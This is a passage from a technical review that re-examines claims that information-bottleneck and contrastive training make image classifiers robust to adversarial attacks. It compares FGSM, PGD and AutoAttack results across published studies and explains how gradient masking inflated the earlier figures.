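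The VIB networks also kept a surprising amount of accuracy under the L2 attack when β was almost zero. At β = 10⁻¹¹, the results were indistinguishable from those at β = 0, where there is no compression penalty. Alemi and colleagues explained this with a theory by Fawzi and others, which shows that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. A linear classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, while a quadratic one also uses products of pairs of pixels. Alemi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian encoder followed by a softmax decoder is approximately quadratic at every finite β.

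Under this explanation, the difference comes from the form of the network, not from compression. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their observation that the encoder's noise shrinks towards zero as β does. A VIB network with hardly any noise is nearly the same as their deterministic network, which scored 0%. A failed search would explain the difference at least as well.

### The re-test with PGD

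Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, based their code on the original code and trained ten networks with different random seeds for each β. Clean accuracy was between 98.2% and 98.9%. All their perturbation budgets are on a scale of 0 to 1.

Under FGSM at 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, they again found large gains over the deterministic network, but accuracy peaked at a compression strength of β = 0.01, whereas they give the original work's best value as 0.1. A peak at 0.1 would be odd, because clean error in the original work rose sharply once β passed about 0.01.

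As mentioned earlier, some networks' above-chance accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was a sign that FGSM was missing adversarial examples. To test whether the gains would survive a stronger attack, the researchers ran PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 on the networks trained at β = 0.01. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy fell as they added restarts and eventually reached zero. They took this as a sign that gradient masking was keeping the attack from exploring the loss efficiently. The small number of steps may also have contributed. Either way, true robust accuracy at 0.2 is zero, because every test image has a known adversarial example.

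At a budget of 0.1, the VIB networks were less robust than the deterministic ones under PGD with enough restarts, although they had been more robust under FGSM. Korshunova and colleagues called their findings inconclusive on whether bottleneck models offer any gain over an undefended network.

Qian and colleagues checked this independently by training convolutional networks, including a VIB network with a 256-dimensional code and β = 0.001, and averaging the results over five runs. At a budget of 0.1, VIB's accuracy under FGSM was 96.5%, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary network. Under 40-step PGD at the same budget, VIB's accuracy was only 43.3%, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary network. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.03% for VIB and 22.9% for the ordinary network.

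The ordinary network had twice as many convolutional filters in each layer, which might explain some of the difference under PGD. It cannot explain why the two networks' robustness ranking reversed when the attack changed.

A variant of VIB that estimated the compression penalty with a separate neural network, instead of the Gaussian formula, did somewhat better. Its accuracy under PGD was 61.3% at 0.1, still well below the ordinary network's, and 0.03% at 0.2. None of these networks trained on attacked images.

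### New bottlenecks, mostly tested with one step

Researchers have continued to propose new compression losses and support them with robustness results on MNIST. Most of these results come from single-step gradient attacks.

Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, wanted to avoid VIB's trade-off between compression and label information. They proved that in the ordinary bottleneck objective, any increase in β lowers I(Z;Y) at the optimum, as long as the code is not already empty. Their alternative uses a second code, S, for everything about the image that the label doesn't determine, such as slant and stroke thickness:

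L = −I(Z;Y) − I(X;S,Y) + I(S;Z)

The objective has no β to tune. Its first term makes Z predict the label. The second requires that the image can be reconstructed from S and the label, so S has to hold the detail that the label leaves out. The third makes Z and S independent, which pushes that detail out of Z.

To enforce independence, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real pairs of codes, which come from the same image, from shuffled pairs, which come from different images, while the encoders learn to make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable. Ideally, Z holds exactly the label information, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common digits. Pan and colleagues estimated that their Z had 2.17 nats of information about the label on test images, compared with 1.99 for VIB at a β chosen to give the ideal amount of compression.

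Pan and colleagues tested robustness with a single-step gradient attack. At perturbation budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the disentangled bottleneck correctly classified 90.2%, 80.0% and 67.8% of the attacked test images, while VIB correctly classified 73.4%, 20.8% and 4.2%. They attributed the difference to the label information that VIB loses when it compresses. But VIB's accuracy on clean images was 97.6%, only 0.6 points below the disentangled bottleneck's, so the lost information made little difference to accuracy without an attack.

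Reaching the ideal they aim for wouldn't guarantee robustness either. In the earlier example with two inputs, both one-bit codes held exactly the label information, but one was a hundred times easier to flip. The comparison also used only one value of β for VIB, 0.01, chosen to match compression levels rather than to withstand attacks. But Korshunova and colleagues found that this value worked best under FGSM, so a poor choice of β may not be the explanation.

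*Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) reported still higher accuracy in the same set-up. Its method also uses a discriminator and shuffled pairs, but here each pair consists of a code and a label. The encoder is trained to help the discriminator tell real pairs from shuffled ones, which is easy only if the code is informative about the label.

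Their theorem gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y) in terms of the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. Subtracting the loss from log 2 gives a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how different two distributions are. Applying an increasing function to that bound gives the bound on I(Z;Y).

For example, suppose the code always identifies the digit. Real pairs always match, while shuffled pairs match one time in ten. The best possible discriminator gives a mismatched pair zero probability of being real and a matching pair a probability of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. Its average loss is 0.168 nats. Under the theorem, this loss gives a bound of 2.30 nats, which is exactly the label information in the code.

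The theorem concerns how much the code reveals about the label for images from the dataset. It does not cover perturbed images, so the evidence for robustness comes from the experiment. After one gradient step of size 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy was 94.6%, 89.6% and 86.1% on test images, and 99.5%, 96.0% and 91.4% on training images. The figures for VIB and the other older methods are identical to those of Pan and colleagues. Neither comparison includes an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

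Yu, Yu and Príncipe (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, removed the noise from the encoder. They estimate mutual information from tables of similarity scores, much as the HSIC penalty does. To find the entropy of a batch of codes, they scale the table so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, then compute

H = log₂( Σ λᵢ^α ) / (1 − α)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues and α is a fixed setting. If all 100 codes in a batch are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If all the codes are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/100 and the entropy is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

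On MNIST, they tested this deterministic bottleneck only with FGSM and described it as slightly better than VIB. Compression probably had little to do with this. Their β was 10⁻⁶ and the estimated information cannot exceed 6.6 bits for a batch of 100, so the penalty adds at most 0.0000066 to the loss. An image classified correctly with 99.9% confidence adds 0.001, about 150 times as much.

Two other methods were tested against attacks with more than one step. In *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021) multiply each feature by a learned number between 0 and 1 and switch off features whose number falls below 0.5. They reported higher accuracy than other bottleneck methods under FGSM and five-step PGD, but the re-tests used 40 steps. Outperforming other bottleneck methods is also weak evidence of robustness if, as in the re-tests,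 VIB is less robust than an ordinary network.

In *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, Zhai and Zhang (2021) trained an encoder together with a network that estimates I(X;Z). The estimator was trained to raise the estimate and the encoder to lower it. "Adversarial" refers to these opposing objectives, as training involved no attacked images. Their method was 72.1% accurate under FGSM at 0.1, compared with 16.4% for VIB and 7.9% for an ordinary network.

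The experiments also used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly makes a linear approximation of the classifier and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary. The score is the size of the change needed to cross that boundary, so larger numbers suggest more robustness. The new method again came first, with an L2 size of 2.20, compared with 1.86 for plain dropout, 1.36 for VIB and 1.13 for an ordinary network. Plain dropout also beat VIB under FGSM.

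Relying on FGSM to measure robustness can be misleading. The nonlinear information bottleneck (NIB), by Kolchinsky and others, estimates compression by comparing the codes of different images instead of using a prior. Zhai and Zhang found that its accuracy under FGSM at 0.1 was 45.1%, nearly three times VIB's. But fooling NIB with DeepFool took a slightly smaller change than fooling VIB did, 1.26 compared with 1.36.

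### What a flat curve can hide

Dorent and colleagues' classifier lost only 8.5 points of accuracy when the attack budget tripled from 0.1 to 0.3, whereas VIB lost 69. Its accuracy at 0.3 was 86.1%, close to the 88.6% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept under Square Attack. If the result held under stronger attacks, a loss that never uses attacked images would nearly match adversarial training.

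FGSM cannot confirm that a classifier is robust, because it tests only one perturbed version of each image at each perturbation budget. Even if the classifier labels that version correctly, it may misclassify others within the same budget.

A larger budget does not always make FGSM stronger. A longer step can land further past a nearby peak in the loss, like the peaks in Gomes's FGSM-trained networks. If the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged at any budget. So if the gradient rounded to zero for 86% of the test images and the network classified all of those images correctly, accuracy under FGSM could never fall below 86%.

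Qian and colleagues' results on undefended networks show how misleading a flat FGSM curve can be. Their ordinary network had accuracies of 91.0%, 88.7% and 86.6% under FGSM at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an even flatter curve than Dorent and colleagues', but only 0.4% under 40-step PGD at 0.3. Their VIB network had FGSM accuracies of 96.5%, 94.2% and 88.4%, higher than the new loss's at every budget, but its accuracy fell to zero under PGD at 0.3.

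A flat curve does not prove masking either, since a robust network also has one. The accuracy of Qian and colleagues' PGD-trained network fell from 97.9% to 94.4% under FGSM over the same budgets, and was still 88.3% under PGD at a budget of 0.3. FGSM alone could not distinguish this network from the ones that PGD defeated completely.

Comparing FGSM figures across papers is even less informative. At a budget of 0.1, VIB's accuracy was 16.4% in Zhai and Zhang's experiments, 73.4% in Pan and colleagues' and 96.5% in Qian and colleagues'. The accuracy of ordinary networks ranged from 7.9% to 91.0%. The papers used different architectures and compression strengths, which can affect accuracy more than the differences between methods that each paper reports.

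The new loss therefore needs the masking checks described earlier before its curve can count as evidence of robustness. The most useful would be PGD with many steps and restarts, Square Attack, and the chance-level check at a budget of 0.5. Pan and colleagues used noisy encoders for all the methods they compared, so attacks on these models should also average gradients over several random draws of the code. These checks take little computation on networks this small.

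The table lists the main results by attack. Where a row gives several budgets, the accuracies are in the same order.

| Method | Attack | L∞ budget | Accuracy on test images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | FGSM | 0.35, 0.5 | About 5%, 1% | Alemi and colleagues |
| VIB | FGSM | 0.35, 0.5 | Higher than the ordinary network, rising with β | Alemi and colleagues |
| Ordinary network | L2 optimisation | No fixed budget | 0% | Alemi and colleagues |
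| VIB | L2 optimisation | No fixed budget | Well above 0% for a range of β | Alemi and colleagues |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 40-step PGD, many restarts | 0.1 | Below the ordinary network | Korshunova and colleagues |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 40-step PGD, many restarts | 0.2 | 0% | Korshunova and colleagues |
| Ordinary network | FGSM | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 91.0%, 88.7%, 86.6% | Qian and colleagues |
| Ordinary network | 40-step PGD | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 87.4%, 22.9%, 0.4% | Qian and colleagues |
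| VIB, β = 0.001 | FGSM | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 96.5%, 94.2%, 88.4% | Qian and colleagues |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 40-step PGD | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 43.3%, 0.03%, 0% | Qian and colleagues |
| PGD-trained network | 40-step PGD | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 97.5%, 94.7%, 88.3% | Qian and colleagues |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | One gradient step | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 73.4%, 20.8%, 4.2% | Pan and colleagues |
| Disentangled bottleneck | One gradient step | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 90.2%, 80.0%, 67.8% | Pan and colleagues |
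| Jensen–Shannon bottleneck | One gradient step | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 94.6%, 89.6%, 86.1% | Dorent and colleagues |
| Deterministic bottleneck | FGSM | Up to 0.3 | Slightly above VIB | Yu and colleagues |
| Gated bottleneck | FGSM and 5-step PGD | Several | Above other bottlenecks | Alesiani and colleagues |
| VIB | FGSM | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.4%, 16.4%, 12.0% | Zhai and Zhang |
| Adversarial bottleneck | FGSM | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 89.5%, 72.1%, 46.4% | Zhai and Zhang |

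## Compression-trained classifiers on larger image sets

The strongest evidence for compression came from two 2020 papers, one by Fischer and one by Fischer and Alemi, that tested CEB on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both used PGD, a multi-step attack, while most of the MNIST results relied on one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, CEB networks trained without attacked images were more accurate under PGD than an adversarially trained network, and much more accurate on clean images.

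### Sixty networks on Fashion-MNIST

Fischer trained 60 networks on Fashion-MNIST, four for each of 15 objectives: ordinary cross-entropy, and VIB and CEB each at the same seven compression strengths, from ρ = −1 to ρ = 5. All had the same architecture, with a four-dimensional code and no other regularisation. VIB used a learned prior, a mixture of 240 Gaussians, so the poor fit of a fixed standard normal prior did not limit its performance.

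Fischer estimated that VIB and CEB codes held nearly the same amount of information about the image at each setting. At ρ = 0, both held 2.3 nats, just enough to distinguish ten classes. CEB still had higher clean accuracy than VIB at every setting.

The attack was targeted PGD under both L∞ and L2 budgets, always aimed at the trouser class, which Fischer considered the most distinctive. It succeeded less often as compression increased. CEB resisted it better than VIB at every setting, and better than the ordinary networks at every setting except ρ = 5, the weakest compression. Since CEB and VIB codes held about the same amount of information, that amount alone cannot explain CEB's advantage. Going from ρ = 0 to ρ = −1 added little robustness and greatly reduced clean accuracy.

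Fischer's measure of attack success makes the networks look more robust than robust accuracy would, because it counts an attack only if it changes a correct prediction to "trouser". Suppose a network labels 100 images correctly, and the attack changes 30 of those labels to "trouser" and 50 to other wrong classes. The attack's success rate is 30%, but the network's accuracy on those images has fallen to 20%.

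Fischer also ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with the default settings of a public library. It succeeded on every image against the ordinary network, on 55.2% against VIB at ρ = 4, and on 35.8% against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0. As in the MNIST experiments, the attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so a failure means only that the search stopped too soon.

The compression penalty for a single image also helped detect adversarial images. A threshold that accepted 95% of clean images caught practically all the adversarial images made for the CEB network at ρ = 0. But these images were optimized only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the detector could add the penalty to the attack's loss and search for images that change the label while keeping the penalty low.

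### Beating adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10 but could attack only the 17 with ρ of at least 1, because the rest had collapsed. They used a Wide ResNet, a deep network with unusually wide layers, which is also the architecture of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

The table gives accuracy without an attack and under 20-step PGD. The L∞ budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Fischer and Alemi chose an L2 budget that was about as hard for the adversarially trained network as the L∞ budget.

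| Network | Clean | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| CEB, ρ from 1 to 5 | 93.9% to 95.1% | Above the ordinary network, often above adversarial training | Up to more than 80% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | About 46% | 45.7% |

Robustness tended to rise with compression under both attacks. When Fischer and Alemi varied the attack budget for some of these networks, those with ρ of 4 or less were more robust than the adversarially trained network at most budgets. They concluded that CEB improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, and that the robustness gained from adversarial training against L∞ attacks did not transfer to L2 attacks.

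The ordinary network had no defence, yet it scored 66% under the L2 attack, 20 points higher than a network trained to resist attacks. This should have raised doubts about the attack. Adversarial training may have transferred badly, but the attack may also have missed adversarial examples for the ordinary network. If so, it could have missed them for the CEB networks too.

The gains depended on removing batch normalisation as well as on compression. Batch normalisation is a standard component that rescales each unit's activations using averages over a batch of images. With it, CEB networks of this architecture rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the L∞ attack, although lower values of ρ still did better. Removing it lowered clean accuracy but raised the ordinary network's L∞ accuracy from 0% to 8%, and many CEB networks then outperformed the adversarially trained one.

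The attack could search only a limited distance because Fischer and Alemi set the step size to 4/3 of the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 8 and 20 steps, each step was 0.53, so a pixel could move by at most 10.7 in total, two thirds of the way across the 16-wide allowed region. Adding steps under this rule makes each step smaller but doesn't increase the total distance a pixel can move. Mądry supplied the figures for the adversarially trained network, so that network may have faced a slightly different attack. Fischer and Alemi call the attacks untargeted in most of the paper but targeted in one place, which matters because targeted attacks are harder to carry out.

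### The transfer attacks

Fischer's own paper included a test meant to rule out gradient masking. Fischer trained a deeper Wide ResNet three times at ρ = 0 and three times at ρ = 5, and kept the most accurate network at each setting. Their clean accuracies were 97.5% and 97.1%. Under seven-step PGD, the ρ = 0 network was more accurate than the adversarially trained network at every L2 budget, and at every L∞ budget except those between 2 and 7.

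Fischer then used PGD to make adversarial examples for two other networks, the ρ = 5 network and the adversarially trained one, and tested them on the ρ = 0 network, which resisted them even better than the direct attack. Fischer concluded that the CEB networks were not masking their gradients, since a transfer attack needs no gradients from its target.

A transfer attack can reveal gradient masking, but its failure is weak evidence that there is none. If the transferred examples had fooled the network more often than direct PGD did, they would have proved that direct PGD was missing adversarial examples. When they fool it less often, the network may have few adversarial examples, or the examples made on the source network may be poor. In the second case, both attacks can fail even though many adversarial examples exist.

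### The re-test on CIFAR-10

Korshunova and colleagues re-tested the claim with a different network, a ResNet-18 followed by the small fully connected encoder from their MNIST experiments. They trained ten networks from different random seeds at each setting and left out the runs that collapsed, most of which had the strongest compression. The remaining networks had clean accuracy above 90%. The ordinary networks had the same structure but no regularisation, so they overfitted the training images.

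They started with the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues, which takes 20 steps of 0.007 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Together, these steps can cross the allowed region for a budget of 8/255 more than twice. With a single run per image, some of the ordinary networks scored higher than the 45.8% reported for the adversarially trained network. Nothing in their training could explain such robustness, so the attack was evidently failing, possibly because overfitting had made the networks so confident that their cross-entropy gradients nearly vanished.

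More restarts lowered accuracy considerably, both for CEB at ρ = 3 and for VIB at β = 0.01. Korshunova and colleagues then ran a stronger sequence of attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and 5 restarts
- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, with 100 steps and 5 restarts
- MultiTargeted, a form of PGD that pursues each wrong class in turn, on the margin loss, with 200 steps and 10 restarts

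Every ordinary network fell to 0% accuracy. The CEB results varied widely between random seeds, even at the same ρ. The best of dozens of networks, trained at ρ = 2, had an atypically high accuracy of 15.8%. Fischer and Alemi had trained only one network per value of ρ, so their experiment could not have shown how much the seed matters.

The re-test shows that an undefended CIFAR-10 network can appear more robust under 20-step PGD than an adversarially trained one, even when its robust accuracy is zero. A high score under that attack therefore does not establish that a CEB network is robust. The re-test does not give the true robust accuracy of Fischer and Alemi's networks, which had a different architecture, no batch normalisation and more varied training images.

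### What the loss surfaces show

To see why PGD was failing, Korshunova and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss of their best CEB network around several test images. Each plot covers a two-dimensional slice of pixel space, with one axis pointing towards the worst attack that PGD found and the other in a random direction. The loss was flat over much of the allowed region, whereas the loss surfaces of adversarially trained networks are typically smooth but not flat.

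Where the loss is flat, its gradient is close to zero and gives PGD little information about which direction to move. A restart helps if it lands on a slope, and switching to the margin or DLR loss can also help.

CEB's penalty may contribute to the flatness. It pulls the features of every training image towards the mean of its class, so the network may learn to give nearly the same output all around each image. The network would be robust if this flat region extended beyond the attack budget, but the penalty applies only at the training images and their noisy codes, and it does not control how far the region extends in pixel space. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that CEB networks could be robust to perturbations much smaller than 8/255, which would be consistent with a flat region that ends inside the budget.

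Flat loss surfaces also undermine the transfer test. One of Fischer's source networks was a CEB network. If its loss was also flat, it would have been hard to find good adversarial examples to transfer using PGD. The other source was adversarially trained, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but its decision boundaries could still differ a lot from those of a CEB network. An ordinary network might have been no better as a source, given how badly plain PGD did against the ordinary networks in the re-test. Whichever source is used, a better test would attack it more strongly, with several losses and many restarts.

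Korshunova and colleagues left open whether CEB gives any real robustness. Some CEB networks did significantly better than ordinary ones under the strongest attacks, but the researchers could not explain the differences between seeds. They suggested that poor initialisation and the difficulty of training bottleneck models may contribute, and that some of the variation may arise because the attack still missed adversarial examples. All three attacks in their sequence follow gradients. The researchers did not include Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, which is the most obvious next test for a network with a flat loss. They proposed looking for settings where CEB reliably converges to more robust networks, and combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or with penalties on the curvature of the loss.

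### VIB on ImageNet

In 2016, Alemi and colleagues ran a small attack experiment on ImageNet, using their VIB classifier on top of a pretrained Inception-ResNet-v2. They took the first 40 validation images, kept the 30 that the VIB classifier labelled correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack to try to make it label each one "soccer ball". They ran the same attack on the original network and on a deterministic version of the VIB classifier.

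The attack always reached its target on the two networks without VIB. It missed on 13 of 30 images (43.3%) with the VIB classifier. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is wide, about 27% to 61%.

According to the caption of the figure that shows the images, every attack changed the predicted label, even when it missed its target. A footnote makes the weaker claim that the attacks that missed "often" caused an error. If the caption is correct, the VIB classifier's accuracy on the 30 attacked images was zero. Alemi and colleagues call the result "partial" robustness because an attacker can still cause errors but has more trouble choosing the predicted label.

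The size of the perturbations is better evidence. The average L2 norm was 43.3 for VIB, 14.4 for the original network and 6.5 for the deterministic classifier. These norms correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 0.084, 0.028 and 0.012 over the 268,203 values in a 299-by-299 colour image. The change was visible in many of the VIB images. As on MNIST, these norms are only upper limits on the smallest changes that would succeed.

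### CEB on ImageNet

Fischer and Alemi tested CEB on ImageNet at a much larger scale. They trained 86 networks based on ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152, some with layers twice as wide and some with AutoAugment, which alters training images in automatically chosen ways. They attacked the networks with PGD aimed at a random wrong class, a much easier test for a network to pass than one that tries every wrong class. From each group of CEB networks, they reported the one with the best clean accuracy, so they did not select for robustness.

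In the journal version of the paper, CEB raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without AutoAugment from 0.3% to 19.8% under an L2 attack. The widest ResNet-152 trained with CEB did best, with 32.0% accuracy under the L2 attack and 20.7% under the L∞ attack. The corresponding network trained without CEB had less than 1% under both.

An earlier version of the paper reports an L∞ attack with 20 steps instead of 10, using the same budget of 16 and step size of 2. The comparable clean error rates are the same in both versions, so the networks are probably the same too.

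| CEB network | Accuracy, 10 steps | Accuracy, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no AutoAugment | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, double width | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-152, no AutoAugment | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| ResNet-152, double width | 20.7% | 19.7% |

Increasing the attack from 10 to 20 steps removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the ResNet-50 networks. With a step size of 2, ten steps can change a pixel's value by at most 20, but the allowed range is 32 wide, so the shorter attack could not always cross it. The ResNet-50 results in the journal version are therefore mostly due to the short attack.

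The ResNet-152 networks lost little accuracy under the longer attack, and their accuracy of 15% to 20% is the best remaining evidence for CEB on ImageNet. This evidence is still weak, because on CIFAR-10 it took restarts, other losses and attacks targeting every wrong class to bring the ordinary networks down to zero, and more steps alone were not enough. Korshunova and colleagues did not test any ImageNet networks, so their results neither confirm nor refute these figures.

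### Simpler penalties and weight decay

Kirsch and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to test their penalty on the squared length of the code. They compared networks trained with this penalty to ordinary networks and to networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights instead of long codes. They added the same noise to the code in the networks with either penalty.

The test combined FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Basic Iterative Method, which takes repeated gradient-sign steps much as PGD does. An image counted as robust only if all four attacks failed on it. Perturbation budgets went up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

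Networks with the code penalty were significantly more robust than the ordinary network and had similar clean accuracy. Weight decay reduced robustness even with the same noise, so the noise alone cannot explain the gain. Robustness was highest at intermediate compression. Too much compression lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and too little made the networks easier to attack. The two penalties based on the variance of the code also improved robustness.

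Counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds is good practice, but it does little to expose masking here because all four attacks follow the network's own gradients and can all fail on the same images if those gradients are close to zero. Masking could also explain part of the contrast with weight decay. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller scores, which keep the cross-entropy gradient usable. This makes a network easier to attack without necessarily moving its decision boundaries closer to the images. Kirsch and colleagues also averaged robustness over all budgets from 0 to 0.1, which gives weight to budgets too small to be a serious test.

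### A causal bottleneck

In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) responded to the re-test by trying to improve the bottleneck. They argued that VIB's code mixes content features, such as the shape of a dog, with style features, such as the grass behind it. Style influences both the image and the prediction, so a network can learn a correlation between them that an attacker can exploit.

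Their remedy borrows the idea of an instrumental variable from statistics. This is a quantity that affects the outcome only through the cause under study and is unrelated to any hidden common cause. Hua and colleagues use random noise added to the features. For each draw of noise rᵢ, they measure how much the output y changes per unit of noise:

wᵢ = ( y with noise rᵢ − y without noise ) / rᵢ

The training loss is the VIB loss plus the differences between these ratios, Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. This added term is zero if the output responds to the features in the same way for every draw.

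The noise is independent of style, as the method requires, but it enters after the encoder has already mixed content and style. The ratio therefore describes how the decoder responds to the code rather than which part of the image the code came from. With a one-dimensional code and a linear output, the ratio is the same for every draw, so the penalty is zero however steeply the encoder responds to the pixels. In the earlier example with two inputs, the penalty would not distinguish the robust code from the one that was a hundred times easier to flip.

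On Fashion-MNIST, Hua and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| VIB | 94.4% | 25.9% | 4.0% |
| Causal bottleneck | 94.1% | 50.8% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.2% | 56.4% | 41.9% |

The causal bottleneck came within six points of adversarial training under FGSM but was almost 28 points behind under PGD. On MNIST, its accuracy under PGD was 53.7%, compared with 41.8% for VIB and 69.8% for adversarial training. The ordinary MNIST network is a weak baseline because its clean accuracy was only 95.1%, compared with 98% or more in the other MNIST experiments.

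PGD found many adversarial examples that single-step FGSM had missed, but the CIFAR-10 re-test showed that 20-step PGD can miss many more. A convincing test would add restarts, a gradient-free attack, and gradient averaging to account for the random codes.

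## Classifiers trained to ignore chosen changes

A compression objective limits how much information the code keeps about an image but doesn't specify what to discard. With an invariance objective, the designer chooses which changes the code should ignore, such as cropping the image or shifting its colours. A network that ignored every perturbation within the attacker's budget would be robust, but in practice designers choose a few kinds of random change for reasons other than robustness.

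### The contrastive loss

The best-known invariance objective is the contrastive loss of SimCLR, a method by Chen and others (2020) that needs no labels. For each image in a batch, training makes two randomly altered copies and encodes each as a vector of length 1. Two copies of the same image are a positive pair, and copies of different images are negative pairs. For a copy with code z, a partner with code z⁺ and other images with codes zᵢ⁻, the loss is

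L = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·zᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

The dot product z·z⁺ measures similarity, from 1 for identical codes to −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives.

Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and two other images have similarities of 0.2 and −0.5. The exponentials are 6.05, 1.49 and 0.37, so the loss is −log(6.05/7.91) ≈ 0.27. Raising the partner's similarity to 1 lowers the loss to 0.22. The negative pairs prevent a trivial solution in which every image gets the same code.

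The set of changes varies between methods. *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (Lawhon, Mao and Yang, 2022) uses a version of SimCLR that crops every image and shifts its colours at random, and also flips some images or turns them grey. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the training of DINOv3, a recent encoder, includes scaling and blur.

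To build a classifier, the designer usually freezes the trained encoder and fits a linear layer, called the linear readout, to labelled images.

### Why random changes miss the worst one

The linear classifier from the first section shows how little these invariances can constrain an attacker. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 moved its score by up to 1.57. Suppose the weights add up to zero and the left half of the weight pattern mirrors the right. Brightening the whole image or flipping it left to right then leaves the score unchanged. The attack can still move the score by up to 1.57, because the maximum change depends only on the attack budget and the sizes of the weights.

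A crop has about four adjustable numbers, for its position and size, and a colour shift has about four more. An attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately. Random crops and colour shifts therefore cover almost none of the directions in which an attack can change an image, although many of these crops and shifts change it far more than an attack would.

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found the same limit with ordinary image damage. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues tested SimCLR on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. On average, SimCLR's accuracy dropped 33% more than a supervised network's. The few corruptions it handled well included changes in brightness and contrast, which were part of its training.

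Training on random changes does not guarantee protection even against the worst change of the same kind. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that training on randomly rotated and shifted images gave relatively little robustness to rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker. Adding attacked images to the positive pairs would address this weakness more directly, but doing so turns contrastive learning into a form of adversarial training.

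### Contrastive training with and without labels

Supervised contrastive learning (Khosla et al., 2020) uses the same kind of loss as SimCLR but chooses the pairs by label. The loss pulls together the representations of all images in a class and pushes apart only those of images from different classes. Comparing the two methods shows the effect of the labels, because their losses have nearly the same form.

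Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) using cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning or self-supervised contrastive learning. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs with the same image alterations, except that cross-entropy used weaker colour shifts. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Image set | Clean | FGSM, L∞ 8/255 | PGD, L2 0.1 | AutoAttack, L∞ 1/255 |
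|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 18.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 38.8% | 34.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% | 13.7% |
| Cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 14.3% | 23.1% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 12.6% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 8.7% |

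The self-supervised networks had the lowest accuracy under every attack. They also had lower clean accuracy, but that doesn't explain the result, because they lost a larger share of it than the supervised networks did. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack removed 85% of their clean accuracy, compared with 75% for supervised contrastive learning and 81% for cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive learning was more robust than cross-entropy on some image sets and less robust on others.

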